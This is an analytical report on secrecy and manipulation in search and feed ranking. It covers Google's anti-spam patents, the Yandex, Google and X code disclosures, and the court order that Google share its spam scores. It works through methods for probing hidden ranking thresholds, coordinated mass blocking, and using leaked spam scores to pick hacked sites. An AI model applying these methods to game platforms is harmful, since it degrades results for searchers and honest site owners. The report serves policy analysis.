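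A spammer with more pages can test in parallel. With 1,023 pages, each carrying a different, evenly spaced amount of the signal, the spammer can find where the penalty starts after a single 70-day wait, as precisely as with ten tests in a row. With 31 pages, the spammer can reach the same precision in two rounds, or 140 days. The first round narrows the threshold to one of 32 intervals, and the second divides that interval into 32 again, which locates the threshold to within 1/1,024 of the original range.

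Random noise makes small effects harder to see. Suppose it shifts each page's position with a standard deviation of 5 places, and the spammer wants to know whether an edit gains 2 places. The usual method is to edit one group of pages, leave a similar group alone and compare the averages. The number of pages needed in each group is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 5² / 2² = 98

The 1.96 sets the confidence level at 95%, so a useless edit appears to have an effect only one time in twenty. The 0.84 sets the test's power, its chance of detecting a real gain of 2 places, at 80%. A spammer with one page would need the same 196 readings, half with the edit and half without. At 70 days per reading, this would take nearly 38 years, while a spammer with 196 pages could take all the readings at once in 70 days.

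The large spammer can learn even more by testing several edits on the same pages. If the spammer applies each of ten edits to half of the 196 pages, in a balanced pattern, one round of testing is enough to estimate all ten effects, provided the edits don't interact. Five rounds a year would cover 50 edits.

Doubling the noise to 10 places would raise the requirement to 392 pages per group, because the number grows with the square of the noise. But it would also shuffle the results more for searchers. A false drop that affects all the edited pages is harder for a spammer to overcome than noise, because averaging doesn't remove it. If the 98 edited pages are on one site and all get the inverse function, a spammer who checks them after a week will be very confident of the wrong answer. The spammer can avoid this mistake only by waiting longer. Changing 98 pages in the same way on the same day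 may also attract attention.

Delay and noise therefore do the most harm to people with only one site, including most honest small businesses, because a spammer or marketing agency with hundreds of pages can recover much of the lost speed.

### Noise in spam scores

Another Google patent, *Reverse engineering circumvention of spam detection algorithms* (Grundman, 2013), describes spammers who test many variations at once. They submit fake business listings that differ only slightly, with invented locations that make a business seem nearby, then search for them to see which ones the engine has removed or demoted. Grundman's defence is to add noise to each listing's spam score before the engine acts on it.

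The scores run from 0 (legitimate) to 1 (fraudulent). In one of Grundman's examples the engine demotes listings above 0.6 and blocks those above 0.8. He limits the noise added to a score x to

B(x) = K × (x − x²)²

With K = 1.6, the limit is 0.1 at the middle of the scale and zero at both ends. A listing that scores 0.1 can move by at most 0.013, so a clearly legitimate business is safe from demotion. A listing at 0.58 can move by up to about 0.095, which pushes it over the demotion threshold about 39% of the time. A listing at 0.62 escapes demotion about as often.

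Grundman then adjusts the formula to allow more noise around the 0.6 threshold and less around the 0.8 threshold. This seems sensible because a mistake at 0.6 only moves a listing up or down the results, while a mistake at 0.8 removes it or lets likely fraud through.

He also suggests calculating the noise from the listing's contents together with, for example, the date. A spammer who submits an identical copy on the same day then gets the same noise and learns nothing new. But slightly different listings get different noise, so the spammers he describes could still average it out by submitting more listings.

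### Costs to owners and searchers

Koningstein acknowledges that legitimate modifications may also change a page's rank, and his functions can apply to those changes. An owner who rewrites a confusing page could see it fall for 20 days and restore the worse version, which also hurts searchers. Even if the owner keeps the new version, the engine ranks a good page below the position it calculated. The delay also keeps a page that has got worse near the top for weeks. In return, searchers see less of a spam page whose score has just jumped, and perhaps less spam overall if spammers give up. Koningstein doesn't report any measurements of either effect.

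The patent also led one commenter on Search Engine Land's *Patent* to wonder whether Google's emails warning site owners about abnormal links were really a test of how they would react. If owners stop believing genuine warnings, Google loses an easy way to get them to fix their sites.

Consultant Jenn Mathews, in Search Engine Journal's *What Is Rank Transition & What Does It Mean for SEO?*, describes sending the patent to clients and bosses to persuade them to wait a few months before judging her work. She had seen one redesigned site's rankings settle after about 90 days, but the site had also gained more than 500 new pages, which could take a search engine weeks to assess without any deliberate delay. Her advice to be patient is reasonable, but a consultant whose work had achieved nothing could give the same explanation, and the client could not check it for months.

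### Whether Google used the method

A patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention, but it doesn't prove that the owner uses it. Still, site owners soon thought Google was using this one. Days after the grant, tedster (2012) wrote on the forum WebmasterWorld, in *Google's Rank Modifying Patent for Spam Detection*, that the patent seemed to explain much of the odd ranking behaviour people had recently reported.

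Even the patent's text gave some reason for caution. It lists stuffing keywords into the META tag, a descriptive field in a page's code, as a spam technique. Danny Sullivan, a search journalist quoted by Search Engine Land, found this odd because Google didn't use that tag. He thought the drafter had put in anything that came to mind, to be safe.

In a May 2013 video, *What's the latest SEO misconception*, Google's then head of webspam, Matt Cutts, described a patent on watching how people change their pages after an update. He said some publishers had read it and wanted to give up, but that the patent's existence "doesn't mean that Google's currently using that technology". Barry Schwartz, in *Google's Matt Cutts*, reported this as a statement that the method was not part of the ranking algorithm. That goes further than Cutts did, as a forum member pointed out in a discussion covered by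 Search Engine Roundtable's *Google's Cutts Say Search Flux Not Meant To Trick SEOs?* (2013). Cutts had told people not to infer from the patent that Google used the method, which left open whether it did.

Bill Slawski, who wrote about search patents for the SEO industry, had drawn attention to this patent when it came out. In his reply to the video, *Avoiding Misinformation from Search Related Patents*, he noted that the original application dated from 2005, so Google might never have used the method, or might have tried it and replaced it. He added that outsiders often can't tell whether a search engine uses a patented process, because its effects may be barely visible. A page that drops and recovers within 70 days fits the patent, but a competitor's edits or an unrelated update could produce the same pattern.

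Cutts came closer to confirming the general idea that December, on the programme *This Week in Google*. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google's Matt Cutts* (2013) quotes him as saying that many of the company's algorithms were "specifically designed to frustrate spammers" and that Google wanted to "break their spirits". His example was hinting to people, a week or two in advance, that their site would drop. That hint was accurate, whereas the early drop in Koningstein's inverse version is misleading because a rise follows it. Cutts's remarks are good evidence that Google used the timing of feedback to wear spammers down, but they don't show that it ever gave them a false result.

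## When ranking code became public at Yandex, X and Google

Site owners couldn't see inside Google's ranking system, so they had to guess whether Google misled spammers on purpose. Between 2023 and 2026, outsiders got to see parts of three ranking systems. A leak exposed source code from the Russian search engine Yandex, Google published internal documentation by mistake, and Twitter, later X, chose to release the code behind its main feed.

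These disclosures resemble natural experiments, in which events outside a researcher's control change the one condition being studied. If secrecy prevents a lot of manipulation, manipulation should have risen after each disclosure. The strength of this evidence depends on what became public and whether anyone measured manipulation.

### Yandex's source code

In January 2023 somebody posted 44.7 GB of Yandex's source code on a hacking forum. According to Techzine, a former Yandex executive called the leak "political" and said that the former employee behind it had not tried to sell the code to competitors. Taylor (2023), in *Yandex Data Leak*, reports that in 2015 a former employee tried to sell the search engine's code on the black market for around $30,000, which a large SEO agency could easily have afforded.

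The files included a list of 1,922 "ranking factors", the SEO industry's name for ranking signals. Hackread's *Yandex Source Code Online Leaked, Company Denies Hack* mentions PageRank, the relevance of a page's text, the age of its content, its number of unique visitors and the share of visitors from unpaid search results. But much of the list was out of date. Russian Search News (2023) counted 244 factors marked as unused and 988 marked as deprecated, which usually means that engineers have replaced them or plan to. That leaves 690, or 36% of the list, and many of those are barely described. Even people who had the code disagreed about the size of the system. TechRadar's *Yandex caught scraping Google SEO code* (2023) gives a later count of 17,854 factors.

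The leak did not include Yandex's anti-spam rules. A manipulator could learn that Yandex counted a site's visitors, but not how it recognised fake ones.

Yandex (2023) responded that the published fragments were outdated and differed from the code it was running, and that it had never used some of them. The company had an interest in playing down the leak, though the many deprecated factors support at least part of its account. It also apologised, because its investigation of the leaked code had found breaches of company policy. Staff had fixed some search problems by hand, for example by adjusting the filters for child pornography. Staff could also recommend any product in Yandex Lavka, its grocery service, without marking it as an advertisement. The code also contained taxi drivers' contact details and licence numbers.

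Most of this was of little use to spammers, but it was useful to customers and regulators. Yandex said it had already fixed many of the problems or was fixing them, and it admitted that its own oversight had failed to catch them earlier.

### Twitter's first release

Twitter published its recommendation code on 31 March 2023, five months after Elon Musk bought the company. DW's *Twitter reveals code showing why tweets pop-up* quotes his promise to open "literally everything that contributes to showing a tweet" within weeks. BGR's *Making Good On Elon Musk's Promise, Twitter Open Sources Its Recommendation Algorithm* reproduces the test he proposed, which was that independent outsiders should be able to work out, with reasonable accuracy, what Twitter would probably show a user.

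The release couldn't pass that test. Twitter held back its advertising code, training data and "model weights", according to the announcement in Vumetric's *Twitter open-sources recommendation algorithm code* (2023). It also left out any code whose release it thought would weaken its defences against bad actors.

"Weights" can mean two things here. A trained model first estimated how likely each user was to like a tweet, reply to it and so on. A simple formula then multiplied each probability by a weight and added up the results:

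score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(reply) + …

Twitter published the weights, w, in this formula. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* points out that negative feedback had a high weight, and that Twitter had already updated the file once since the release. Twitter withheld the numbers inside the trained model, which turn a tweet and a user's history into probabilities, so a reader could see how much weight a reply had but not which tweets Twitter expected people to reply to.

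CSMaP, a New York University research centre that studies social media and politics, criticised these gaps. In its *Twitter's Transparency Theater*, Solomon Messing says Twitter published the code for fitting its most important model but not the model itself, which gave the release "the flavor of transparency". Critics could still use some of what Twitter published. *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, also from CSMaP, cites an observer who noticed that the first proposed change to the public code was to reduce the boost for verified accounts, a status Twitter was by then selling.

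### Coordinated blocking

Twitter's code also lowered an account's reputation score when other people unfollowed, muted, blocked or reported it, so a group that wanted to silence someone could agree to do all four. This weakness was soon listed in the CVE system, a public catalogue of software flaws. Its entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, *CVE-2023-29218*, classes it as a denial-of-service attack because it can take away most of the target's audience, and rates it as easy to carry out.

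According to the entry, attackers exploited the flaw in March and April 2023. Twitter published the code on the last day of March, so any attack in March happened either within hours of the release or before it. Some attackers may not have needed the code, because it is easy to guess that a flood of reports will hurt an account. The code confirmed this and also showed that quiet actions such as muting counted, which is less obvious. The entry doesn't give the number of attacks in either month.

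Twitter disputed that this was a flaw. By June 2023, the entry included Twitter's reply that letting negative reactions affect ranking was "a conscious design decision, rather than a security vulnerability". The entry lists no fix.

Twitter had reason to count blocks and reports, because they help identify abusive accounts. But links are useful too, and search engines learned to discount those from link farms while still counting the rest. Twitter could in principle have done the same with blocks from accounts that acted together. The reporting that Park and Park's argument for openness relies on happened quickly, with a public report on GitHub and a database entry analysed by 11 April, but the flaw apparently wasn't fixed.

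### Google's leaked documentation

*Secrets from the Algorithm* (King, 2024) describes Google's leak as internal documentation for the Content Warehouse API, an interface to the data that Google stores about web pages and much else. The leak contained no source code. The documentation covers 2,596 modules with 14,014 attributes, which are named pieces of stored data, such as a page's count of good clicks. Some attributes have a sentence of explanation.

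King used the repository's history to date the upload to 27 March 2024 and the removal to 7 May. By then an outside service that collects software documentation had copied the files, and Google had released them under a licence that lets anyone reuse them. King later found that versions with very few explanations had already been public for two years in Google's software libraries for Java, Ruby and PHP, as he reports in Search Engine Land's *How SEO moves forward with the Google Content Warehouse API leak*. Any manipulator who noticed them could have used them long before the leak became news, so the news date is a poor starting point for measuring the leak's effects.

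About 8,000 of the attributes relate to search, and the others belong to services such as YouTube and Google Assistant. Gandhi, writing for the competition-policy site ProMarket, compares the leak to a list of ingredients without the recipe. King stresses that the files contain no scoring functions, so they don't show how much weight an attribute has or, in most cases, whether Google uses it at all.

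Even so, several attributes seemed to contradict what Google's staff had told the public:

| Subject | Public statement | Attribute in the files |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation of a whole site | "we don't really have 'overall domain authority'" (Gary Illyes, 2016) | siteAuthority, "applied in Qstar" |
| Clicks | "Using clicks directly in ranking would be a mistake" (Illyes) | goodClicks, badClicks and lastLongestClicks |
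| Holding back new sites | "There is no sandbox" (John Mueller, 2019) | hostAge, for sandboxing "fresh spam" |
| Browsing data | Google doesn't use Chrome data for ranking (Mueller and Matt Cutts) | chromeInTotal, a site's views in Chrome |

King calls some of these statements lies, but softens the charge by saying that Google probably meant to mislead spammers, along with many legitimate SEO consultants. If he is right, the Google spokespeople's statements had the same purpose as the rank changes proposed in Koningstein's patent.

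Of the four rows, the evidence is strongest for clicks, because Pandu Nayak's account of Navboost independently confirms that Google uses them in ranking. The description of siteAuthority names the quality score that uses it, which is evidence of more than storage, although King concedes that Illyes may have been denying only the use of a commercial metric called Domain Authority. The hostAge description mentions fresh spam, so Mueller could have been right that ordinary new sites face no general waiting period. The evidence is weakest for the Chrome attribute, which proves that Google stored the number of views, but Google could have done so for testing or reporting rather than ranking.

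Google confirmed that the files were genuine but said that some might be outdated or incomplete, according to Gandhi. This caution is reasonable, since King had also noticed deprecated features. The search consultant Marie Haynes argues that the files are help for developers who build on Google's cloud services, not ranking code. She is right that they aren't code, but King's view that Google meant them for internal use seems better supported, because they link to pages that only Google staff can open.

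The names can also mislead. One module refers to "Baby Panda", which some people connected with a recent Google update aimed at unhelpful content. Someone who knew Google's systems later told King that the name referred to an older system.

The leak therefore mainly gives manipulators ideas to test. At about ten tests per hidden threshold, working through all 8,000 search attributes would take 80,000 tests. A few of the leaked descriptions save some of that work. Google apparently records when a page last changed significantly, which suggests that putting a new date on an old article won't make it look fresh. It also stores which result held a searcher's attention longest, so a visitor paid to click and leave at once may hurt a site more than help it.

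### X publishes its weights

In January 2026 X released a new version of the code for its For You feed, which selects posts for each user. The central component, Phoenix, is a neural network based on the Grok models from Musk's company xAI. The older ranker used hundreds of features that engineers defined by hand, such as whether a post contained an image. X (2026) states in the documentation that it has removed "every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". Phoenix instead uses the posts a user has liked, replied to or shared to predict the probability that the user will react to a new post in each of 15 ways, including blocking its author. As in 2023, a formula multiplies these probabilities by weights and adds up the results.

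At first X disclosed less of the formula than Twitter had. It withheld the weights, the parameters of Phoenix and the training data, according to heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm*. Readers of the code could see that a block counted against a post but not by how much. The EU had fined X €120 million the month before for transparency failures, and heise online suggests that X may have published the code partly to placate regulators. Researchers quoted in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) said the release was of little use for understanding the platform.

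X added a small trained version of Phoenix in May. But Roberg, in *xAI open-sourced their ranker. It doesn't compile*, found that the published code still couldn't run as a whole. The code referred to more than sixty named settings, including the weights for likes and reports, but the file that should have contained them was missing.

In July, Musk promised to open all of X's code after a security review and to let third parties check that the live system matched it (TechNews, *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開*, 2026). X published the working weights on 13 August (Antipov, *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, 2026). The new release was 10 to 15 times the size of the previous one, according to Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*. X still withheld the systems that use Grok to predict whether a post breaks its rules, so that bad actors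 couldn't learn to get around them.

Within a day, people were turning the weights into advice. Malk, in *Elon just dropped the ENTIRE X algorithm*, told readers that a shared link was worth 40 likes and that people still trying to collect likes were "invisible". Another claim circulated that one report cancels 468 likes, because a report has a weight of −234 and a like 0.5. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains why this is wrong. The weights multiply the predicted probability that a particular viewer will take a given action, and the formula never counts the likes and reports a post already has.

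Suppose Phoenix gives a viewer a 5% chance of liking a post and a 0.01% chance of reporting it. The like adds 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025 to the score, and the report subtracts 234 × 0.0001 = 0.0234, so the two nearly cancel out. Reports need a large weight because they are rare, and in this example the viewer is 500 times as likely to like the post as to report it.

This makes coordinated attacks harder to plan than in 2023. Fifty reports hurt a post only if they lead Phoenix to predict that other viewers will report or dislike it too; they don't subtract 50 × 234 points from it. Whether they change the prediction depends on the trained model, and outsiders can't determine that from the published weights. The weakness behind CVE-2023-29218 may therefore be smaller, or it may just be harder for outsiders to see.

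### Rewards in public, detection in private

X has kept changing the weights since August. According to Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, the penalty for a predicted "not interested" grew in four steps from 43.2 points in August to 55.72 in early December. Over the same period, the value of a like seems to have risen from 0.5 to 0.708. A copied link is worth 20 points, so its value fell from 40 likes to about 28. Malk's headline figure was out by almost a third within four months, but the advice to prefer copied links to likes was still correct.

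Keeping up with new releases takes less effort than the size of the code suggests. Mick counted 15,000 new lines in the December release and says he reads each release with the help of the AI model Claude.

X has also added checks against people who chase the published rewards. Kahawatungu's *X Algorithm Update* describes a spam check for posts that beg readers to copy the link. Another check labels replies that arrive too quickly for their author to have read the post, though X doesn't publish the time limit. For 30 days, X hides such a reply from the For You feed and doesn't notify the person it answers. Mick adds that posts that push people to reply may get no credit for predicted replies, but he couldn't confirm that this rule was active because one of the switches that control it isn't in the public code.

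X publishes what it rewards but hides some of its methods for detecting cheating. Google similarly publishes guidelines and keeps its formula secret, but X's published material includes numbers.

The hidden part isn't necessarily hard to find. If the limit for quick replies is under a minute, six tests, each halving the remaining range, would locate it to within a second. A tester with two accounts can see whether a notification arrives. Since the label applies only to a single reply, not the whole account, a failed test does the tester little harm. X has also begun testing a tool called Under the Hood, which shows users the labels on their own accounts and posts. Honest users need this information, but a spammer with access could use it to see the result of each test. X limits the trial to a random selection of accounts that are at least a year old and have posted ten times in the past month,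 which should keep out most throwaway accounts.

Honest users gain from the published code. According to Kahawatungu, none of the formula's 30 measures involves hashtags, so people can stop paying for advice about them. A trained model could in principle still learn to treat posts with many hashtags differently. The code also showed that the check on quick replies exempts accounts above a certain number of followers. Owners of small accounts, who could previously only suspect unfair treatment, can now complain about a specific rule.

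### What a list, a weight or a model gives away

A list of signals helps a manipulator who doesn't know where to begin. A shorter, more current list helps more, so Yandex's 690 live factors were probably more useful to manipulators than Google's 8,000 search attributes.

Knowing the weights helps a manipulator more when they apply to things the manipulator controls, such as links and loading speed in a plain sum of signals. X's weights apply to predictions, so an author who knows that a copied link is worth 20 points still has to write a post whose link Phoenix predicts people will copy.

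A complete trained model would help manipulators most. They could run it on their own computers, try thousands of drafts and publish only the best one, without X seeing the tests. Dave Aitel's exception for web applications, which attackers can't normally copy and study at home, would no longer apply. Private testing would be easier still because X designed Phoenix so that a post's score doesn't depend on the other posts under consideration. This removes the noise from competitors that makes search engines hard to test.

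The small model X released in May is only a partial step in this direction. It has two layers, and X calls it "mini", so a draft that does well on it may do badly on the live system. Outsiders also lack the user histories that the model needs as input. A reader of Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* (2026) similarly complained that people who want to improve the code can't do much with it without X's users and posts. Daniel Tunkelang's old idea that personal preferences could make rankings harder to manipulate partly applies here, because X keeps the histories private even when it releases the weights. But a spammer doesn't need to please any particular user, so a few invented histories of typical users might be good enough.

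Trained models make source code less informative to critics. In 2023, anyone could find Twitter's boost for verified accounts by reading the code. *Code of X's Algorithm Published* (2026), from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, quotes an expert who argues that Musk no longer needs programmers to write his political preferences into the system, because the model has learned that anger keeps people on the platform. If so, reading the code will not reveal what the model has learned.

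Researchers can still study what the feed shows people. Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* describes a study in which 715 American users installed a browser extension that recorded their feeds. The algorithm was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with users' reported values. This method works whether or not the code is public, but it requires data. CSMaP complained that Twitter was ending researchers' free access to its data in the same period that it published its code. For this kind of work, the data would have been more useful than the code.

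### Whether manipulation increased

None of these accounts compares manipulation before and after disclosure at any of the three companies. King and Gandhi examine what was in Google's files, not how spammers used them. The study of 715 users measured which posts X amplified. X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, replied that the company had since given predicted replies to friends a 15-fold boost and that rage bait had fallen sharply. Even if he is right, the drop resulted from a change in ranking and isn't evidence of how disclosure affected manipulation.

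Such a measurement would be possible. Suppose spam made up 10% of a search engine's results before a leak and 11% afterwards. To detect the difference with 95% confidence and 80% power, as in the earlier example of testing an edit, a researcher would need

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.11 × 0.89) / 0.01² ≈ 14,700

results from each period. Spam might also have been rising everywhere, so the researcher should compare the engine with one that had no leak, which raises the number to about 29,000 results per engine and period. Results for similar queries tend to resemble each other, so the real requirement would be higher. It would still be within reach, because Bevendorff and colleagues collected up to 148,000 results per engine in each round of their study of product searches. Their study was running when Yandex's code leaked, but it didn't cover Yandex, and it ended six months before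 Google's upload.

The researcher would have to start before the leak, and nobody knows when a leak is coming. Planned releases such as X's make this easier. But X changed its weights and spam checks repeatedly after August, so comparing July with December would mix the effects of publication with those of X's response. Google's case has a similar problem because Google was adding AI-written summaries to its results the same month the leak became news.

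The lack of measurements doesn't help either side of the argument. Malk's advice shows that people tried to use X's weights, but not that they succeeded or gained more than they would have by guessing. None of the three services visibly collapsed, but that doesn't show that secrecy is useless, because a small increase in spam could easily go unnoticed, and the companies may have prevented a larger one by working harder on their defences.

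The case that disclosure is harmless is weaker still because parts of each system stayed private. Yandex's anti-spam rules didn't leak, X withheld its systems for predicting violations, and Google's files contained no thresholds. Even perfect measurements would therefore have shown mainly what happens when manipulators learn which signals a system rewards. They would have shown much less about the danger of revealing how a system detects manipulation, which became the more pressing issue when a US court ordered Google to share its spam scores.

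## The court order to share Google's spam scores

The order came from the same antitrust case in which Pandu Nayak explained Google's ranking signals. In August 2024, Amit Mehta, a federal judge in Washington, ruled that Google had unlawfully maintained monopolies in general search and search text advertising. Google had paid browser developers, phone makers and mobile carriers billions of dollars to make its search engine the default. Mehta (2025) set out what Google had to do in response in *United States v. Google LLC*, his opinion of 2 September.

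Udi Manber gave two reasons for secrecy, competition and abuse. The competition argument carried less weight in this court because Google had broken competition law and Mehta wanted to give its rivals a better chance. Google could still argue that anything it gave to rivals would reach spammers.

### What Google has to hand over

Mehta ordered the data sharing because of Google's scale. People enter nine times as many queries on Google as on all its rivals combined, and 19 times as many on mobile devices. Google uses these queries to decide which pages to collect, how often to revisit them and how to rank them. Mehta found that Google's exclusive contracts had contributed to this advantage, and he considered data sharing a reasonable way to reduce it. He also let Google keep paying for default placement, which he thought made the sharing more necessary. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Without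 a Payment Ban, What Can We Expect* argues that the remedies won't do much about the original conduct while those payments continue.

The federal government and a large group of states, as plaintiffs, asked for more than they got. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025), entered on 5 December, gives "qualified competitors" the first two items below.

| Data | Must Google share it? |
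|---|---|
| For each page in the web index: an identifier, the address, duplicates, the dates Google first saw and last crawled it, its spam score and a device flag | Yes |
| User data behind two ranking systems, Glue and RankEmbed | Yes, at least twice |
| Data used to train Google's generative AI models | No |
| Data for rebuilding the Knowledge Graph, Google's database of facts | No |
| Advertising data | No |
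| Algorithms, ranking signals and finished language models | No |

Glue is a huge log of queries and what users did with the results. RankEmbed is an AI model, trained on search logs and scores from human raters, that helps find and rank pages.

Each competitor gets one snapshot of the index data, taken around the time the competitor qualifies. The snapshot doesn't include the pages themselves, so the competitor still has to collect them. A spam score helps by indicating which addresses to skip. Search Engine Roundtable, citing the court documents, reports that Google uses spam scores, along with quality and popularity signals, to decide what to crawl.

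Mehta wrote that Google would not have to produce data that is "largely a product of engineering and innovation". According to the marketing company Momentic, this is why he refused to order Google to share its popularity and quality signals. But a spam score seems to fit the same description, since Google calculates it with detection systems that its engineers built. Mehta also noted that the index data was comparable to what Google had once shared with Yahoo Japan under a contract, which weakens any claim that sharing such data must be disastrous. However, the data Yahoo Japan received may not have included spam scores, and Google chose that partner itself.

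### Reconstructing a ranking from its results

A competitor can still learn how Google ranks pages without seeing the algorithms. The Glue data covers 13 months and includes every web result that Google returned for a query, in order. Nayak thought far less data would be enough to approximate some of Google's signals.

The invented search engine from the start of this report shows how. Page A had 0.5 for links, 1.0 for its title and 0.5 for speed, and page B had 0.7, 0.5 and 0.9. B ranked first, so

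0.2w₁ + 0.4w₃ > 0.5w₂

where w₁, w₂ and w₃ are the weights for links, title and speed, and add up to 1. The left side is largest if speed has all the weight that the title doesn't. Even then, 0.4 × (1 − w₂) must exceed 0.5w₂, which means that w₂ is below 0.45. A single pair of results has shown that the title counts for less than 45% of the score, and thousands of pairs would narrow all three weights much further. The outsider does need to know each page's signals, which is easy for titles and harder for links.

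The US Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' Remedies Responsive Proposed Findings of Fact* (2025) argues that Google could share both the index data and the user data without "risk of reverse engineering". That claim seems too strong for the user data if Nayak was even partly right, although a model could imitate Google's results without using the same formula.

The judgment also requires Google to supply competitors with live search results for five years. These can cover up to 40% of a competitor's US queries in the first year and a declining share after that. A direct feed of results would be very useful for probing Google's ranking, so the judgment limits it to queries from human users in the United States. Google may also keep its ordinary restrictions on scraping the results.

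Google's economic expert, Kevin Murphy, testified that years of forced disclosure would give Google less reason to improve its search engine, because rivals would share the benefits. The plaintiffs' expert, Tasneem Chipty, replied that stronger rivals would force Google to keep improving. Mehta took Murphy's concern seriously but thought Google had exaggerated it. He dropped provisions that directly involved Google's ranking technology and refused to order regular updates of the index data.

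### Safeguards against leaks

To qualify, a competitor must meet data security standards, agree to regular audits, pose no risk to national security and show that it plans to invest and compete in search or search advertising. It must also requalify every year. The plaintiffs called the yearly check "unnecessary red tape" and preferred to investigate companies that aroused suspicion. Mehta sided with Google in the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), published with the judgment. He reasoned that audits examine past conduct, and by the time one begins "the mischief has likely already occurred".

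Competitors also receive the data under a licence. They may not sell or share it without permission from the court or its Technical Committee, five experts who help enforce the judgment. They may use it only to serve users through a search engine, search ads or an AI product. The plaintiffs worried that these terms would rule out joint ventures with AI companies, so Mehta allowed competitors to ask for exceptions.

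These rules give competitors good reasons not to pass on the scores deliberately. They offer less protection against theft, because security standards make a break-in harder but the licence binds only those who sign it.

### "Fighting spam depends on obscurity"

In January 2026 Google appealed and asked Mehta to suspend the orders on data and live results during the appeal. The Star's *Google asks US judge to defer order forcing it to share data* (2026) reports that Google didn't ask to postpone other requirements, such as the one-year limit on default contracts.

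Elizabeth Reid, Google's head of search, supported the request with a sworn statement. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Monopoly Appeal Legal Docs Mention Search Signals* (2026) quotes her as saying that "Fighting spam depends on obscurity" and that a spam-fighting signal loses its value once outsiders know about it. She thought a leak or breach at a competitor was realistic because the data is so valuable. She explained that spammers often buy or hack legitimate websites and replace the contents, and that they could use the scores to find sites Google considers low-risk.

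Suppose a spammer can break into 1,000 sites, 200 of which have low spam scores, but only has time to attack 50. Choosing at random, the spammer would hit about ten low-scoring sites. With access to the scores, the spammer could choose 50 low-scoring sites. This is Reid's most convincing point, because the spammer doesn't need to understand how Google calculates the scores. It still depends on how quickly Google recalculates a site's score after the site's contents change.

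A hacker who wants to redirect visitors without Google noticing could also use the crawl dates to look for sites with long intervals between visits. If Google revisits every page on a site at a fixed interval, the time since the last visit will average half that interval across a snapshot of the site's pages. An average of ten days suggests that Google visits each page about every 20 days.

Spammers could also try to copy the detection system by downloading the pages, training a model to predict the leaked scores and testing their own pages on it in private. The snapshot would be an incomplete guide, though, because it contains only pages that made it into the index. Google tries to keep spam out of the index, so much of the worst spam would be missing. The judgment also doesn't require Google to reveal the thresholds at which it acts on a score.

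Reid's broader claim that a signal loses all its value once outsiders know about it goes too far. Google kept using links to rank pages long after Brin and Page published the idea. Knowing about a signal makes it easier to fake, but how much easier depends on the money and effort needed to fake it.

### How quickly a stolen score goes stale

Public Knowledge, a non-profit group that works on competition and internet policy, opposed Google's request in a brief filed on 5 February 2026. It argued that Google updates spam scores continuously, so a single disclosure would not give spammers a permanent guide.

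The speed at which the scores go out of date makes a large difference to the risk. Suppose that five competitors hold the data for six years and that each has a 1% chance of a breach in any year. The chance of at least one breach is

1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 26%

If the scores are useless to spammers after one year, only breaches in each competitor's first year matter, and the chance drops to 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5%. These figures are invented and assume that breaches are independent. Google could estimate how quickly the scores actually age by comparing old scores with current ones, but the passages from Reid's statement that Search Engine Roundtable quotes contain no such comparison.

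Some of the information in a snapshot will probably stay useful after the scores are out of date. Someone who trained a model on last year's scores might still learn which kinds of page Google finds suspicious, even if many individual scores had changed. Competitors will also probably qualify at different times and receive different snapshots, so anyone who stole two could see which pages Google had reassessed.

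Public Knowledge also argued that even if fighting spam depends on obscurity, that doesn't make the scores a trade secret, because a trade secret must give its owner an economic advantage. This is less persuasive, since better spam detection does seem to give a search engine an advantage over its rivals. Whether the scores legally count as a trade secret also doesn't affect whether a leak would produce more spam.

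Reid warned that extra spam would damage Google's reputation. Public Knowledge's brief mentions a 2020 internal study in which Google made its search results substantially worse for about three months and lost less than 1% of revenue. That suggests a rise in spam might cost Google little, at least in the short term, though it could still harm people who click on the spam.

### The ruling on Google's request

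A court deciding whether to suspend a judgment during an appeal considers how likely the appeal is to succeed, whether the party asking would otherwise suffer irreversible harm, whether a delay would hurt others, and what the public interest requires. Google relied heavily on the claim of irreversible harm. MLex's *Google files reply supporting partial stay of US search monopoly suit ruling* (2026) quotes Google's complaint that the plaintiffs "do not explain how the consequences of these provisions could be undone" if Google won the appeal. That is a fair point about secrets, because a competitor's engineers would still know what they had learned from a file after deleting it.

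Mehta denied the request in May 2026 without prejudice, so Google can make it again. MLex's *Google denied move to stay judgment in US DOJ search monopoly suit* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs opposed a suspension "only for now", because the sharing was still months away. Mehta agreed with them, writing that neither the court nor the parties had "any concrete point of reference for the harms" that sharing might cause.

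This was still the latest known ruling in December 2026, with no reported decision on the appeal. Mehta's order therefore didn't settle whether Reid was right about spam.

Even sharing the scores would be a poor test of her prediction, which is about what happens once spammers have them. If competitors keep the scores safe and spam doesn't increase, that will show only that the safeguards worked.

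### When gaming is a real danger

In a 2019 article, *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, the law professors Ignacio Cofone and Katherine Strandburg examined how courts and regulators should treat claims like Reid's. They argued that people can game a decision system only in limited circumstances, even when they know a lot about it. Whether they can depends on how closely the system's measurements match what it is supposed to find out, how easily people can change those measurements, and whether the changes lead to wrong decisions.

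By this test, publishing the importance of loading speed does little harm, because the usual way to score better is to make the page faster, which also helps visitors. Revealing the exact weight of links is riskier, because site owners can buy links without improving anything, and the engine will then rank the wrong page first. Revealing the date on which Google first saw a site carries a risk between these two, because nobody can change the date but a spammer can buy an old site.

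Much of Cofone and Strandburg's argument concerns people such as loan applicants and job candidates, who often can't change much about themselves. Web pages are far easier to change, and a spammer can make thousands of them. Search is therefore one of the areas where the claim that disclosure would lead to gaming is most plausible.

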